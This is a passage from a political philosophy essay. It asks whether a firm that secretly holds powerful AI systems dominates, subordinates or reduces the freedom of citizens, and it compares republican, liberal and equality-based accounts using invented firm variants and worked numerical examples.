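| Republican freedom (Pettit) | Yes | Only unchecked ones |
| Freedom as independence (List and Valentini) | Yes | All of them |

List and Valentini would agree with Pettit about variant A, where citizens can use their accounts only because the leaders let them. They would disagree with him about a fair law that forces the firm to open its doors. Like Mill, they could say that the law reduces the leaders' freedom and then ask whether the reduction is justified.

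Carter and Shnayderman object that freedom as independence can't distinguish between people who face very different dangers. They discuss the Patriot Act, which gave the United States government wide security powers, and its effect on two men. Joe is a white Christian who lives with his family in rural South Dakota and works in insurance. Musa is a devout Muslim student from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics in the United States. On List and Valentini's theory, the law reduces both men's freedom equally, because the government could use its powers against either of them. On the liberal theory, it reduces Musa's freedom much more than Joe's.

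The same difference could arise in variant A. If the leaders acted against anyone, they would be more likely to start with a journalist investigating the company than with a dairy farmer. The journalist seems to have more to complain about. Carter and Shnayderman also point out that if possible interference already makes a person wholly unfree, actual interference can't make her any less free. List and Valentini suggest that robustness could come in degrees, which helps with some comparisons, but Carter and Shnayderman reply that even a low standard of robustness would leave nobody free to do anything.

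### Exposing people to a risk

Even if the liberals are right that citizens in variant A have lost almost no freedom, the leaders may have wronged them by exposing them to danger. Herington (2019), in *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, compares three women whose lives are the same until they have a heart scan on their thirtieth birthdays. Ava learns that she has a defect with a 30 per cent chance of killing her each year. Bao has the same defect, but the laboratory mixes up the results and tells her she is healthy. Carol is healthy and knows it. All three then live outwardly identical lives until they die in a car accident on their fortieth birthdays.

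Ava seems worse off than Carol because she spends ten years afraid. The disputed question is whether Bao is also worse off than Carol. No one, including Bao, ever knows about her defect, and it never hurts her. But most of us would choose Carol's life over Bao's if we had to pick one at the start.

Claire Finkelstein argues that even a risk nobody knows about can harm a person, because people want to be secure and the risk frustrates this desire. Stephen John argues that risks to a person's vital needs make it harder for her to form and carry out reasonable plans. Herington rejects both arguments. He doubts that satisfying a desire benefits someone who never finds out about it, and he thinks that a person who knew for certain that she would keep her health would have no reason to want it to be secure as well. Against John, he argues that Bao can plan as well as Carol because she believes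 she is healthy. Herington concludes that feeling secure and believing oneself secure can make a life better, but that being secure does so only by preventing losses.

Like Bao, citizens in variant A face a danger that they don't know about and may never suffer from. If Finkelstein is right, the firm is already harming them, and the harm principle applies to it now. If Herington is right, the firm has not harmed them, and the principle can justify only precautions against what the firm may do later.

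But no one imposed the risk from Bao's heart. Herington chose such a case because he thinks that imposing a risk can wrong people without harming them. A neighbour who plays with explosives in his basement may be treating you as less than his equal even if your house never catches fire. The firm's leaders likewise know that their systems endanger other people and have decided on their own to let the danger continue. Someone can agree with Herington that no citizen's life is going worse and still think that the leaders owe citizens an explanation.

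We impose risks on one another all the time, so anyone making this argument needs to explain which ones are wrong. Carter and Shnayderman observe that pedestrians can fairly ask why there are no barriers to stop cars from running them over at crossings. A good answer is that accidents are unlikely and barriers would be very expensive. Many pedestrians also drive, or use goods that arrive by road. The firm might have a similar answer if its research were valuable and safeguards were costly. But its leaders haven't even told a regulator about its systems, which would be a fairly cheap safeguard.

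### Two invented firms

An example with made-up numbers shows how much these views differ. Two firms, Summit and Vale, hold secret AI systems. Summit could close off 80 of a citizen's 100 options, including her money, work and travel, but there is only a 0.1 per cent chance each year that it will. Vale could close off only 4 of her options, but there is a 5 per cent chance each year that it will. Summit's leaders then appoint a scrupulous board, which halves the chance of misuse, but they can dismiss the board.

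| | Summit | Summit with its board | Vale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options it could close | 80 | 80 | 4 |
| Chance of misuse in a year | 0.1% | 0.05% | 5% |
| Expected loss of options in a year | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

The last row multiplies the first two. It simplifies Carter and Kramer's measure, which counts combinations of options rather than single options, but it shows how they would reason. For a citizen within reach of both firms, Vale is two and a half times as bad as Summit, and five times as bad once Summit has its board. Vale's chance of misuse is fifty times as high, so Summit would reduce her freedom more than Vale does only if it could close off more than fifty times as many options.

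The total expected loss also depends on how many people each firm could reach. If Summit could reach ten million citizens and Vale only 100,000, the expected loss would be 800,000 options a year from Summit and 20,000 from Vale. Summit would be worse for the country, even though Vale would be worse for each person it could reach. The board would halve Summit's total to 400,000, which is still twenty times Vale's.

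A republican would rank Summit as worse for each citizen too, because it has unchecked power over far more of her basic liberties. For Pettit, the low chance of misuse doesn't reduce this domination, and neither does the board, since Summit's leaders can get rid of it whenever they like. A liberal would find this the strangest part of the republican view, because the board has made everyone safer. A republican would reply that citizens still depend on the leaders' willingness to keep the board.

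Mill's principle doesn't provide a ranking of the two firms. Neither has harmed anyone, but both might. Misuse by Vale is much more likely, at about 40 per cent over ten years compared with about 1 per cent for Summit without a board, so precautions against Vale are easier to justify. But a government may also reasonably guard against an unlikely disaster, and Mill gives no formula for weighing that against a likely nuisance.

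If imposing a risk can be wrong, which firm wrongs each citizen more also depends on how we judge risks. Vale does if only the expected loss matters, but Summit may if it is especially bad to gamble with nearly everything a person has. The board counts in Summit's favor either way, because it lowers the risk and shows some concern for the people who face it, though it doesn't make up for Summit never having told them.

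### What liberals would say about variants A and C

In variant A the firm can already interfere with people, while in variant C its secret systems only speed up its research. Mill's principle would not justify punishing either firm. It could justify requiring the firm in A to register its systems, because a single decision by its leaders could do great harm. The case for registration is weaker in C, because the firm would have to make further discoveries before it could harm anyone, and Mill was wary of governments that act on remote dangers.

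Carter and Kramer would say that citizens in A lose a little freedom, in proportion to the chance that the present leaders or their successors will interfere. They would lose it even if they didn't know about the firm, since Kramer denies that people are unfree only if they know that someone has prevented them from doing something. Citizens in C may also lose some freedom, because the measure includes people's future options. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the firm in C has a 10 per cent chance of gaining Summit's power next year, and that its reckless leaders would then have a 2 per cent chance of misusing it. The overall chance of misuse is 0.2 per cent, twice Summit's. A liberal could therefore object more strongly to the firm in C than to Summit, even though only Summit has the power now.

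Pettit would deny that the firm in C dominates anyone yet, but he and the liberals would both ask how likely it is to gain the power to do so, and they would use the same evidence to answer. They disagree about A, where Pettit thinks the leaders' good character is irrelevant and Carter and Kramer think it is the main consideration.

For those who object to imposing risks, it matters in both variants what the leaders know and what they could easily do to reduce the risk. The leaders in A know they are endangering people and could reduce the danger by telling a regulator. The leaders in C may not know whether their research will ever give them power over anyone. If they have good reason to expect that it will, they can't excuse their silence on the grounds that it hasn't happened yet.

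## The equality view: what is wrong is ranking below someone

Republicans and liberals both judge the firm by what its leaders could do to citizens, though they disagree about how much an unlikely use of power counts. Niko Kolodny argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that people who object to masters and servants are mainly objecting to one person standing above another. On his view, citizens have this complaint only if they rank below the firm's leaders. It isn't obvious that people can rank below someone whose power they have never heard of.

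### The complaint about inferiority

Kolodny argues partly by elimination. As Wilson (2024) explains in his review of *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny starts from political beliefs that most people share, such as the belief that a state has to justify ruling its subjects. He then asks whether two kinds of claim can explain them. Claims to improvement are claims on other people to make one's situation better, for example by keeping the streets safe, and claims against invasion are claims on them to leave one's body, and perhaps one's property, alone. Kolodny imagines an ideal state that satisfies every claim to improvement and uses force almost entirely in justified defence. Its subjects would have no complaint of either kind, yet he thinks the state would still need to justify itself, because it puts some people above others.

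Kolodny's argument by elimination depends on a complete list of alternatives. Republicans would add domination to the list, since the officials of an ideal state might still have unchecked power. Kolodny therefore has to answer them separately, and he argues that they object to mere possibilities. Kolodny (2024) describes his case as cumulative. He uses the same method on discrimination and democracy, so a reader who doubts the example of the state might find another one convincing.

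Pettit, who summarises the theory to answer it, identifies three ways in which one person can rank below another. The clerk's employer may have power over her, for example if he can fire her. He may have more power than she does over other people, for example if councillors return his calls and ignore hers. Or he may enjoy higher regard for no good reason, so that the chair of the meeting thanks him for coming and tells her to be brief. The councillors and the chair could favour him even if he had no means of interfering with her, so inferiority includes more than domination.

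Kolodny adds that greater power subordinates someone only if it registers in what people think or do. He calls the stronger person Hyman and the weaker one Loman, and lists three ways in which this can happen:

1. Hyman uses the power.
2. Hyman endorses it, for instance by welcoming it, accepting gifts that Loman gives to placate him, or wanting other people to think more highly of him because of it.
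3. Loman submits to it, by fearing what Hyman might do, feeling grateful that Hyman hasn't done it, or acting as if he felt either of these things.

Any one of these is enough. A clerk who flatters her employer is submitting even if she privately despises him, because insincere deference counts. But a boss who can fire his staff at will does not subordinate them by having that power if he wishes he didn't have it and they never think about it. Pettit would say that he still dominates them.

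Kolodny uses what he calls tempering factors to explain why many inequalities that people notice are harmless. A flight attendant can give passengers orders, but only on the aeroplane. A teacher can set a pupil an essay but can't choose the pupil's friends. An inequality is also less objectionable if it is brief, if the weaker person can easily leave, or if the two people are equals in some other relationship, as the clerk and her employer are when they vote. Caste and bondage, Kolodny's extreme cases of inferiority, lack these factors. The firm's power would lack most of them too if people knew about it, because it would extend to most of a person's life and nobody could easily escape it.

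Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can rank above or below one another, and that calling a person inferior to a collective body is "a kind of category mistake". This doesn't excuse powerful organisations. He also says that the state, without its robes and badges, is just other people, so citizens can still rank below the officials who make its decisions.

### What the theory implies about the firm

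In variant A, the leaders have not used their power over outsiders, and no outsider fears them or is grateful for their restraint. So a secret lead does not seem to subordinate anyone.

Kolodny's list leaves one doubt about this, because it includes a powerful person who merely welcomes his power. The firm's chief executive might privately enjoy knowing that he could ruin anyone in the country. Pettit assumes that the weaker person must also be aware of this attitude in some way. Without that assumption, a man could subordinate millions of strangers just by privately enjoying his power over them. According to Icardi's *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (2025), Kolodny also requires some interaction before one person can have greater power over another, so he seems unlikely to want this result.

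In Variant B, by contrast, the firm has announced its systems. Citizens may now worry about offending the chief executive, ministers may hurry to take his calls, and he may come to enjoy it. The announcement would then have created the subordination, even though the systems' capabilities had not changed. It need not have this effect, since people might not care and the chief executive might refuse special treatment. Icardi quotes Kolodny as saying that inequalities of power do not make an objectionable hierarchy unless a disparity of regard accompanies them. If so, it matters a good deal whether people start to treat the chief executive as their better.

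A firm could subordinate people by bluffing. Kolodny counts "real or believed greater power", so if the announced systems didn't work but everyone believed they did, people would fear and defer to the firm just as much. Pettit largely accepts this, quoting Hobbes's line that "reputation of power is power". Pettit also counts a credible threat as interference, and a firm can make credible threats if its bluff is convincing. The firm would lose this power once someone exposed the bluff.

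The company itself does not subordinate anyone in any of these cases, because it is not a human being. The chief executive might, if the decisions are really his. If he shares them with a board, citizens might rank below several people at once. Wilson suggests that the conditions Kolodny sets for an acceptable state may also apply to firms. For example, officials should use no more discretion than their jobs require, and the people subject to their decisions should have an equal opportunity to influence those decisions. A shareholders' vote would not give citizens equal influence, because most of them own no shares. Sparrow's friendly superintelligence could not subordinate anyone either, since it is not a natural person, although he thinks it would be our master.

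### Do these results count against the theory?

It seems perverse that the leaders can avoid subordinating people by keeping quiet. Suppose a landlord has secretly kept a key to a tenant's flat. If he tells her, she may start trying to stay on good terms with him. But nobody would advise him to keep the secret so that she can go on feeling like his equal. He should tell her and hand over the key.

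Kolodny can agree, because he doesn't claim that inferiority is the only ground for complaint, and he accepts that being subject to another's power may also be objectionable. Citizens in variant A might still have claims to be safe from the firm. An announcement can be right overall even if it gives people a new complaint.

This reply saves the theory from an absurd result but weakens its case against republicans. Kolodny says that claims against inferiority better capture what republicans are trying to express. But if the tenant has a complaint about the key before she learns of it, that complaint is not about rank. A defender of Kolodny could say it is about the risk of a burglary or an unwelcome visit, which liberals can already explain. Anyone satisfied with that explanation can combine a liberal account of risk with Kolodny's account of rank and do without the concept of domination.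 Kramer's example of the gentle giant supports this combination, because the villagers seem neither endangered by her nor inferior to her.

Pettit's own worry is that subordination could be remedied while the power behind it remains unchecked. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has power over his wife, Nora, under the law and customs of the time. If Nora's problem is subordination, Pettit argues, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well disposed towards her, and perhaps by regretting the power the law gives him. Nora could also solve it by refusing to submit, which implies that she may be partly to blame if she doesn't. By the same reasoning, modest executives and defiant citizens in variant B could end the subordination between them while the firm kept its ability to shut people out of their accounts. Pettit accepts that changing the law would help greatly with subordination,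 but it would be only one remedy among several, whereas domination can't end until the power is checked.

### Vulnerability or rank

Kolodny appeals to the ordinary meaning of words such as "mastery" and "servitude". He says they refer to subordination to another person, and that exposure to another's will is not specific enough. Pettit thinks this is quite wrong. He argues that a master is someone with power over others, and that this power is likely to make him rank above them once people know about it. The first complaint of those he controls will "surely be that they are vulnerable", and their second will be their low rank.

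Neither etymology nor the example of slavery can settle this. Pettit, quoting the philosopher Jake Zuehl, notes that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined" because so many things are wrong with them. Cases that contain only one of the two evils are more useful.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Andreas Schmidt's case of vulnerability without rank. Two equally skilled gunslingers live where there is no law, and whichever draws first can kill the other. Schmidt says they dominate each other. Callum Zavos MacRae replies that each depends on the other's will but isn't dominated, because the complaint against masters and tyrants was always about unequal status. Each gunslinger seems to have a complaint whether or not we call this domination.

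The firm could produce a similar situation by giving its systems to everyone, so that any citizen could lock any other out of a bank account. Nobody would rank below anyone else, yet most people would want the old arrangement back. This favours Pettit, but not decisively, because a liberal would point out that somebody would almost certainly use the systems.

An outside check on power would not cure some cases of low rank. Melvin Rogers has studied nineteenth-century black American writers, including David Walker and Maria Stewart, who wanted to end white Americans' arbitrary power and also to change how white Americans regarded black Americans. A law can take away someone's power to interfere and leave his contempt intact. Kolodny's theory covers the low rank that remains, which a theory of unchecked power can miss.

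Pettit's conclusion that domination and subordination are different evils, though some cases involve both, is therefore more convincing than either side's claim to explain everything. Citizens in variant A are vulnerable, but this does not yet make them rank below anyone.

### Does a mugger dominate?

Kolodny looks for inferiority in relations between individuals. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, also connects domination with status, but she looks for its source in a society's laws and customs. She imagines a mugger who points a gun at you in a park and demands your valuables. Pettit says the mugger dominates you. Gädeke asks when he starts to dominate you, and whether he dominates anyone else.

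If a mugger dominates only the person he holds at gunpoint, domination is hard to tell apart from interference. But if he dominates everyone he could shoot, he dominates a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. Pettit counts someone as dominated only if the mugger has his gun with him and knows he could use it on that person. Gädeke thinks this condition still misses the difference between a mugger and a slaveholder.

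She finds that difference by changing the circumstances. An ordinary mugger has what she calls an opportunistic capacity to interfere, because he relies on finding you alone and loses his chance if a police officer walks by. A slaveholder has a robust capacity, because the officer would take his side. Gädeke calls people like the officer peripheral agents. They need not dominate the slave themselves, but the slaveholder's power depends on their support or acceptance. On her account, only a robust capacity counts as domination.

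On the equality view, whether a mugger dominates anyone depends on the society he lives in. If people there tolerate the mugging of women, but the authorities would punish him for robbing men, he dominates the women he notices in the park but not the men. In a society of equals he would dominate nobody, even though his gun would be just as dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of a man who has escaped from slavery in the American South and robs an elderly slaveholder. He may be able to beat the slaveholder to death, but it would be strange to call him the dominating party when the law treats him as property.

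Gädeke thinks such arrangements can also dominate people who face no particular dominator. A woman in a sexist society may avoid men altogether and still live under norms that give her no say. Gädeke calls this systemic domination, while Pettit sees only a risk that someone will come to dominate her. Icardi uses the idea against Kolodny, arguing that an unemployed person can stand low in a social hierarchy without being the inferior of any identifiable employer.

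Hasan goes further in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, holding that the institution of slavery, rather than the master, dominates the slave, and that labour law, rather than the boss, dominates the worker. He rejects what he calls the facilitation view, on which institutions merely help one agent to dominate another. If that view were right, he argues, there would be no essential difference between a tyrant who uses law and custom and a bandit who uses a gun.

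Requiring official backing for domination would be a mistake. *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination* (Blunt 2015) criticises earlier theories that require it, because they imply that nobody dominates a trafficked person in illegal debt bondage. Gädeke avoids this problem by including informal customs and failures to enforce the law. But the more failures she includes, the harder it is to exclude the ordinary mugger, since he too succeeds only because nobody stops him.

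### Chance advantage or protected power

The firm in variant A resembles both the mugger and the slaveholder. Property law lets it own its computers and keep strangers out of its buildings. In many countries, trade-secret law lets a company sue an employee or a rival who takes its confidential technical information. Courts would therefore help the leaders keep their lead and keep it secret. The engineers who honour their confidentiality agreements would be peripheral agents in Gädeke's sense.

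But the law that protects the lead does not permit the leaders to use it against people, just as a mugger with a licence for his gun and a legal right to keep his bag closed may not rob anyone. A slaveholder could call on the courts when he exercised his power, while the leaders would be committing a crime if they locked people out of their bank accounts.

To apply Gädeke's test, suppose an engineer tells a newspaper about the systems. If a court or regulator would then step in and be able to stop the leaders, their power depended on luck in avoiding discovery. Gädeke could call them dangerous but would have little reason to say they dominated anyone. If officials would do nothing, because no law covers such systems or because they think the company is too important to confront, the power is robust. Variant B is the clearer case of domination on this view, since everyone already knows about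 the firm and nobody has the authority to stop it. Gädeke would still ask whether the arrangement gives citizens a lower standing than the people who run the firm.

The officials might also try to stop the leaders and fail. Gädeke sets aside gods and aliens that could overpower humanity without any social support. She maintains that no human could gain robust power over others unless other people at least tacitly allowed it. A large enough lead in AI might be an exception, and it is hard to see how people could tacitly allow something they didn't know about. She accepts that domination is widespread where effective institutions are absent, because this favours the strongest. Citizens whose government couldn't restrain AI developers might be in a similar position, even in variant C, where the firm can't yet do anything to them.

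Pettit does not accept that power needs this kind of backing. He still holds that a mugger who takes advantage of a chance opportunity can dominate you, even if the mugger generally has little power. On his view, the leaders in variant A dominate citizens whether they owe their position to trade-secret law or to luck.

Gädeke replies that this threatens what is distinctive about republicanism. Good institutions can abolish slavery, but they can't make every assault impossible. If a chance opportunity to assault someone is domination, institutions can at most make interference unlikely, which is what Carter and Kramer already care about. Pettit can answer that domination comes in degrees, and a mugger who will probably go to prison dominates less than one who won't. That seems reasonable, but it makes the probability of punishment important to a theory that was supposed to give little weight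 to the probability of interference.

Their disagreement also affects what citizens should ask for. If the leaders have their advantage by chance, exposing them and taking it away may be enough. If laws and business customs sustain the power, replacing the leaders, or even closing the firm, would leave the next developer free to build the same lead in secret.

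## When the possibility of interference counts as a power

Pettit says that a mugger who finds you alone in a park dominates you, and Gädeke worries that this makes domination too common. Other critics think Pettit's view makes domination universal, since there are always people who could gang up on you. Citizens in variant A would then have no special complaint against the firm's leaders, because every crowd they walked through would have power over them too. Republicans therefore need to explain when the possibility of interference amounts to somebody's power to interfere.

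### The coalition problem

*Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem* (Dowding 2011) gave this objection its name. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Dowding writes that for any individual at any time "there is always a coalition of others" who could stop them from doing a given thing. When the clerk stands to speak at the council meeting, any four members of the audience could carry her out of the hall. Only their decency stops them, and republicans don't think that is enough to make her free.

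List and Pettit answer that only an organised group can dominate. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a lecture hall full of students who could drive their professor out if they all chose to. An ordinary class has no power over the professor, because the students are only a collection of individuals. They would have that power if they had agreed to act after one more surprise quiz.

This answer fails if unorganised people can also have powers together, and republicans seem to need them to.

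### Three masters and a slave

In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) imagines a slave with three masters. Any two of them together can interfere with the slave, but none can do so alone.

Suppose first that Marcus wants to attack the slave and is looking for a partner, but Gaius and Titus refuse out of kindness. Simpson says that Gaius and Titus each dominate the slave, because the attack would go ahead if either changed his mind. Oddly, Marcus does not dominate him, because he can achieve nothing while the other two refuse.

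Now suppose that Marcus is kind too, so that two masters would have to change their minds. Simpson argues that the three masters together still dominate the slave. The slave would still be wise to stay in favor with all of them, and Pettit treats the need for ingratiation as a sign of unfreedom. Besides, only Marcus's character has changed, and republicans deny that a master's good character can make a slave free.

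Simpson gives a more realistic example from rural India. A young Dalit, a member of the group that the caste system treats as untouchable, draws water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker. When an angry Brahmin, a member of the highest caste, looks for someone to join him in an attack, the young man's safety depends on the bystanders' refusal. If every villager came to reject caste, he could draw water without a thought of danger. By republican reasoning, he still wouldn't be free, because only the villagers' convictions would protect him, and they could abandon those convictions as easily as a kindly master could lose his temper.

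If that is right, the same is true of everyone, including kings and generals, because only other people can protect you from a gang, and they could form a gang too.

Republicans might reply that unorganised people have no power as a group. But Pettit also holds that a state does not dominate its citizens if the people can resist it, in the last resort by revolution. No citizen can carry out a revolution alone, and the people as a whole are not an organised agent because they have no settled way of making decisions. Simpson calls such a group a team. He borrows Pettit's example of holidaymakers on a beach who can save a drowning swimmer by forming a human chain. It is already true that they can save him, although no one has yet joined hands.

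Simpson uses this to pose a dilemma for republicans. If people who have not yet joined forces can have a power together, the three kindly masters have power over the slave, and any strangers who could combine against you have power over you. If they can't, the people have no power over the state, and the state dominates everyone. He concludes that freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue, as many older republicans thought.

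### Changing one will at a time

Kolodny had suggested a test that republicans could use to avoid this result, although he does not endorse the test. Under it, an agent has power over you if the agent would succeed in interfering with you if it willed to, with everyone else's will kept as it is, as far as possible. Simpson calls this the Can Do test.

If we hold other people's wills fixed, the law can count as protecting someone. Ruth's employer, the bully from the earlier example, would like to fire her, but a tribunal would give her the job back. If we were also allowed to imagine the tribunal siding with him, no tribunal could ever make anyone free.

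The test yields the result republicans want about the masters. When Marcus is hostile, Gaius or Titus could bring about the attack by changing his own mind, so each has power over the slave. When all three are kind, no single change of mind is enough, so none of them has power over the slave.

Simpson objects that this test also implies that nobody can save the swimmer and nobody can resist a tyrant, since no individual could do either alone. He therefore adds a second test, Can Do Together, in which we imagine that several people who could coordinate all decide to interfere, while everyone else's will stays fixed. The three kindly masters would then succeed. Simpson sees no good reason to ignore this joint power. Republicans say it doesn't matter how unlikely interference is, so they can't dismiss the masters' power on the grounds that two changes of mind are less likely than one.

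Kolodny's version of the coalition problem covers far more people. In a passage that Pettit quotes, Kolodny asks whether you would suffer interference if every other will, including "corporate or artificial" ones, were set on interfering with you. He thinks you plainly would. Since republicans hold that any kind of will can dominate, he argues, their view leaves people no way to escape domination. His own theory avoids the problem because a group that has never formed does not rank above anybody.

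### Groups that are ready to act

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, accept much of Simpson's argument but deny that people have a team's powers just because they could form one. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people who live nearby could overpower her, though one could not. To attack her together, they would have to meet three conditions:

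1. Each of them wants the two of them to attack her.
2. Each knows that the other wants this, and knows that the other knows.
3. Both know of a way to do it, such as a time and a place to meet.

Even if two neighbours secretly want to attack the jogger, they can't do it together while neither knows that the other wants to. They also can't easily find out, because in a healthy society anyone who suggested an attack would risk becoming an outcast. So the jogger has no reason to fear or flatter every pair of people in the neighbourhood.

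Some groups lack only the wish to interfere. If the members had that wish, they would all know they shared it, and they would know how to act on it or at least how to get together and make a plan. Lovett and Pettit call such a group a capable team and hold that it does dominate. In their example, a black customer enters a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers have planned nothing and said nothing, but they already dominate the newcomer because each knows that the rest will back him up if he orders the newcomer to leave.

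This also gives them an answer to Simpson's dilemma. Citizens may be ready to resist a government that breaks the constitution, because everyone expects protesters to find support and civic groups know how to organise them. That doesn't mean the same citizens are ready to attack a neighbour. The norms that would bring people onto the streets against a coup would also turn them against anyone who tried to raise a mob.

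The reply works well for the jogger but less well for the masters. Lovett and Pettit admit that three men in this position might very easily reach an understanding, and that the slave would then have good reason to fear them. But they say the masters don't dominate the slave until they reach one. The slave's freedom could then depend on whether the masters had ever discussed the matter. Kolodny objects that the masters' ignorance that they could act together is hardly the kind of outside constraint republicans ask for. Pettit thinks this is irrelevant, because people without that knowledge don't yet have any power that could be constrained.

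The reply also protects some people better than others. A hated minority may always live among capable teams, as the café example shows. Simpson warned that readers in rich and stable countries underestimate how easily crowds turn on people, and called it a triumph of governance when crowds rarely do so. Lovett and Pettit quote the passage with approval because they think a government makes people freer when it makes mobs harder to raise.

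On Lovett and Pettit's account, the young man at the well is free once every villager would expect the others to defend him. That seems right, but the law and the balance of strength are the same as before, and only his neighbours' convictions have changed. The outside check on each possible attacker is now other people's decency. This is closer to Simpson's conclusion about virtue than Lovett and Pettit acknowledge.

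### "Possible for" and "possible that"

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit generalizes the reply in a way that recalls his 2008 distinction between powers people already have and powers they might acquire. It may be *possible for* an existing agent to interfere with you if it wants to, or only *possible that* some agent will gain this ability. Both possibilities give you reason to worry in proportion to how likely interference is, but only the first also puts you under someone's power.

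Kolodny describes republicans as worrying about what happens in imaginary worlds. Pettit replies that a power is a fact about the actual world. A loaded gun, for example, differs from an unloaded one even if nobody fires either.

He places two situations under "possible that". In one, the agent does not exist yet, as with strangers who might form a gang. In the other, the agent exists but lacks the resources to dominate anyone, though it may one day acquire them. Variant C seems to be an example of the second, since the firm exists but its secret systems cannot yet do anything to people outside it.

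### The four variants

The coalition problem offers little defence to the leaders in variant A. Lovett and Pettit use corporations as an example of organised agents because corporations have chains of command and can keep employees in line by promoting or dismissing them. The audience at a council meeting has no such organisation, so it does not pose the same threat to citizens.

Even if an AI firm is organised only to run a business, its leaders could adopt a new aim at their next meeting. Lovett and Pettit say that a company's will covers a narrower range of matters than a person's, but Pettit has since distinguished groups that make plans from groups that only carry out ready-made ones. For example, a local council can decide how to deal with a new danger, while the lifeguards it hires have a set of drills for cramp, currents and rocks. The leaders of an AI firm are more like the council.

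The engineers are a harder problem. If the leaders decide to lock people out of their accounts and everyone else's will stays fixed, the result depends on what the engineers are already disposed to do. The leaders have the power if the engineers would carry out the order or the AI systems could do so without them. If the engineers would refuse, the leaders are in Marcus's position, and citizens depend on the engineers as the slave depends on Gaius and Titus. Variant A rules out a refusal by stipulating that the leaders can interfere at will. Critics of a real firm would have to show that its staff would obey or that its leaders could do without them.

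Variant B gives the same result, since announcing the systems doesn't change what the leaders can do with them. But once all citizens know about the firm, and know that everybody else knows, they may become a capable team that is ready to resist it. In variant A they can't, because none of them knows there is anything to resist.

In variant D, the leaders would fail if they alone turned hostile, because the regulator would step in, so on the Can Do test they have no power over citizens. But if the leaders turned hostile, the regulator could let the interference happen by deciding not to step in, much as Gaius could by joining Marcus. Simpson would say that the firm and the regulator together dominate citizens even while both mean well. Lovett and Pettit would say so only if the two were already prepared to cooperate, for instance because officials hoped for jobs at the firm and everyone understood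 that they would not step in.

In variant C, nothing would happen to citizens today if the leaders turned hostile, so the test finds only possible future domination.

### A tool that is one week away

That verdict is less secure if the firm in variant C lacks only one program that its research systems need to reach people's accounts. Suppose its engineers know how to write that program and would need a week.

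If we treat the firm like the three masters who have not talked, it does not dominate anyone yet. Lovett and Pettit hold that being within easy reach of a power is different from having it. But under the Can Do test, the firm seems to have the power already. If its leaders decided today to lock a citizen out of her bank account, and nobody else's will changed, she would lose access next week. The test has no time limit, and a very short one would be strange, because a master who lives a day's ride from his slave dominates him even before setting out.

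The comparison with the rider seems better, because each of the three masters needs somebody else's agreement before he can act, whereas the firm needs only a week's work from staff who will do it when the leaders ask.

We can't extend this reasoning to every power someone might acquire, because then anyone who could gain power with enough time and luck would already dominate everyone. Simpson notes that Pettit requires a capacity to interfere to be "more or less ready to be exercised". To apply this phrase, we can ask whether the leaders' decision would be enough, or whether they would also need luck or other people's help. We can also ask whether anyone could discover what they were doing and stop them before they finished.

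| What the firm in variant C still lacks | Would its leaders' decision be enough? | Could outsiders stop it in time? | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program its staff can write in a week | Almost certainly | No, if the work stays secret | Domination now |
| A year of training on chips it has yet to buy | Only if suppliers deliver | Perhaps, if someone asks what the chips are for | Unclear |
| A discovery that nobody knows how to make | No | Probably | Possible future domination |

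Pettit can accept that there is no sharp line between having the means to interfere and being able to build them, since domination comes in degrees. But the line matters a good deal in his theory, because citizens are supposed to gain a new complaint about power when the engineers finish the program. It is hard to believe that they have this complaint on the Friday when the work ends but lacked it on the Monday, when the leaders could have ordered the work. On his theory, the firm could also avoid ever dominating anyone by always leaving the last component unbuilt.

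A republican could close this loophole by counting an agent as powerful once its own decision would reliably give it the means to interfere and nobody could stop it in time. This makes the distinction between having a power and acquiring one matter less, as Kramer thought it should. The test still excludes gangs that might form, because no single agent's decision would form them, and a firm whose plans depend on a lucky discovery.

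### Powers too small to matter

An agent may already have a power that seems too trivial to call domination. *Micro-domination* (Lazar 2021) discusses the work of Christopher McCammon, who imagines a neighbour who owns the only swimming pool for a hundred miles. You might do her small favours so that she keeps letting you swim, but nobody would worry much about it. Cécile Laborde describes a tennis pupil so in love with his instructor that he would do anything she asked. McCammon calls both kinds of case "cheap domination", and thinks that a theory that implies they are domination must have gone wrong.

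McCammon therefore limits domination to people who can impose their will. They must be able to make refusing them worse than going along with them, for a very wide range of things they might want. The pool owner can get you to feed her cat but not to leave your husband. The leaders in variant A could demand almost anything from someone whose money, work and messages they could cut off, so they clearly meet this condition.

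McCammon's account fits the firm's other ability, deception, less well. If the firm secretly fed someone false information, it would not be asking her to cooperate, so she would have nothing to refuse. A firm that could deceive people but not coerce them might therefore dominate them on Pettit's account, which counts misrepresentation as interference, but not on McCammon's.

Lazar doubts that we should exclude trivial powers. Bankers with high guaranteed salaries might depend on their boss for their Christmas bonuses, and so laugh at his jokes, vote as he votes and work unpaid hours to impress him. Lazar thinks it reasonable to say that the boss dominates them, and equally reasonable not to care very much. Our instincts about which relationships are harmless are also not very reliable, since republicans of the past complained about tyranny but saw little wrong with the treatment of slaves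 and wives.

Excluding trivial powers can also hide serious ones. In what Tom O'Shea calls micro-domination, someone has power over many choices that matter little individually but a great deal together. O'Shea's example is a psychiatric patient whose ward staff decide when he may use the telephone and whom he may spend time with. Lazar adds a factory manager who allocates the shifts each week. A week of the most repetitive work does a worker no lasting harm, but years of it can injure her permanently. Each of these powers might pass Pettit's eyeball test on its own, so checking them separately could miss the domination.

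An AI firm could have power of this kind. Suppose it could delay a job application by a day, push a shop down a list of search results, or send a benefit claim for a second check. Each would be a nuisance that people might put down to bad luck. But if the firm could do all of them to the same person for years, it could keep her poor without ever locking her out of anything. The firm in variant C might therefore come to resemble the firm in variant A through a series of small tools, none of which seemed worth reporting, so it would be a mistake to wait for one spectacular ability before saying that it had.

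### Banks, drug companies and cloud providers

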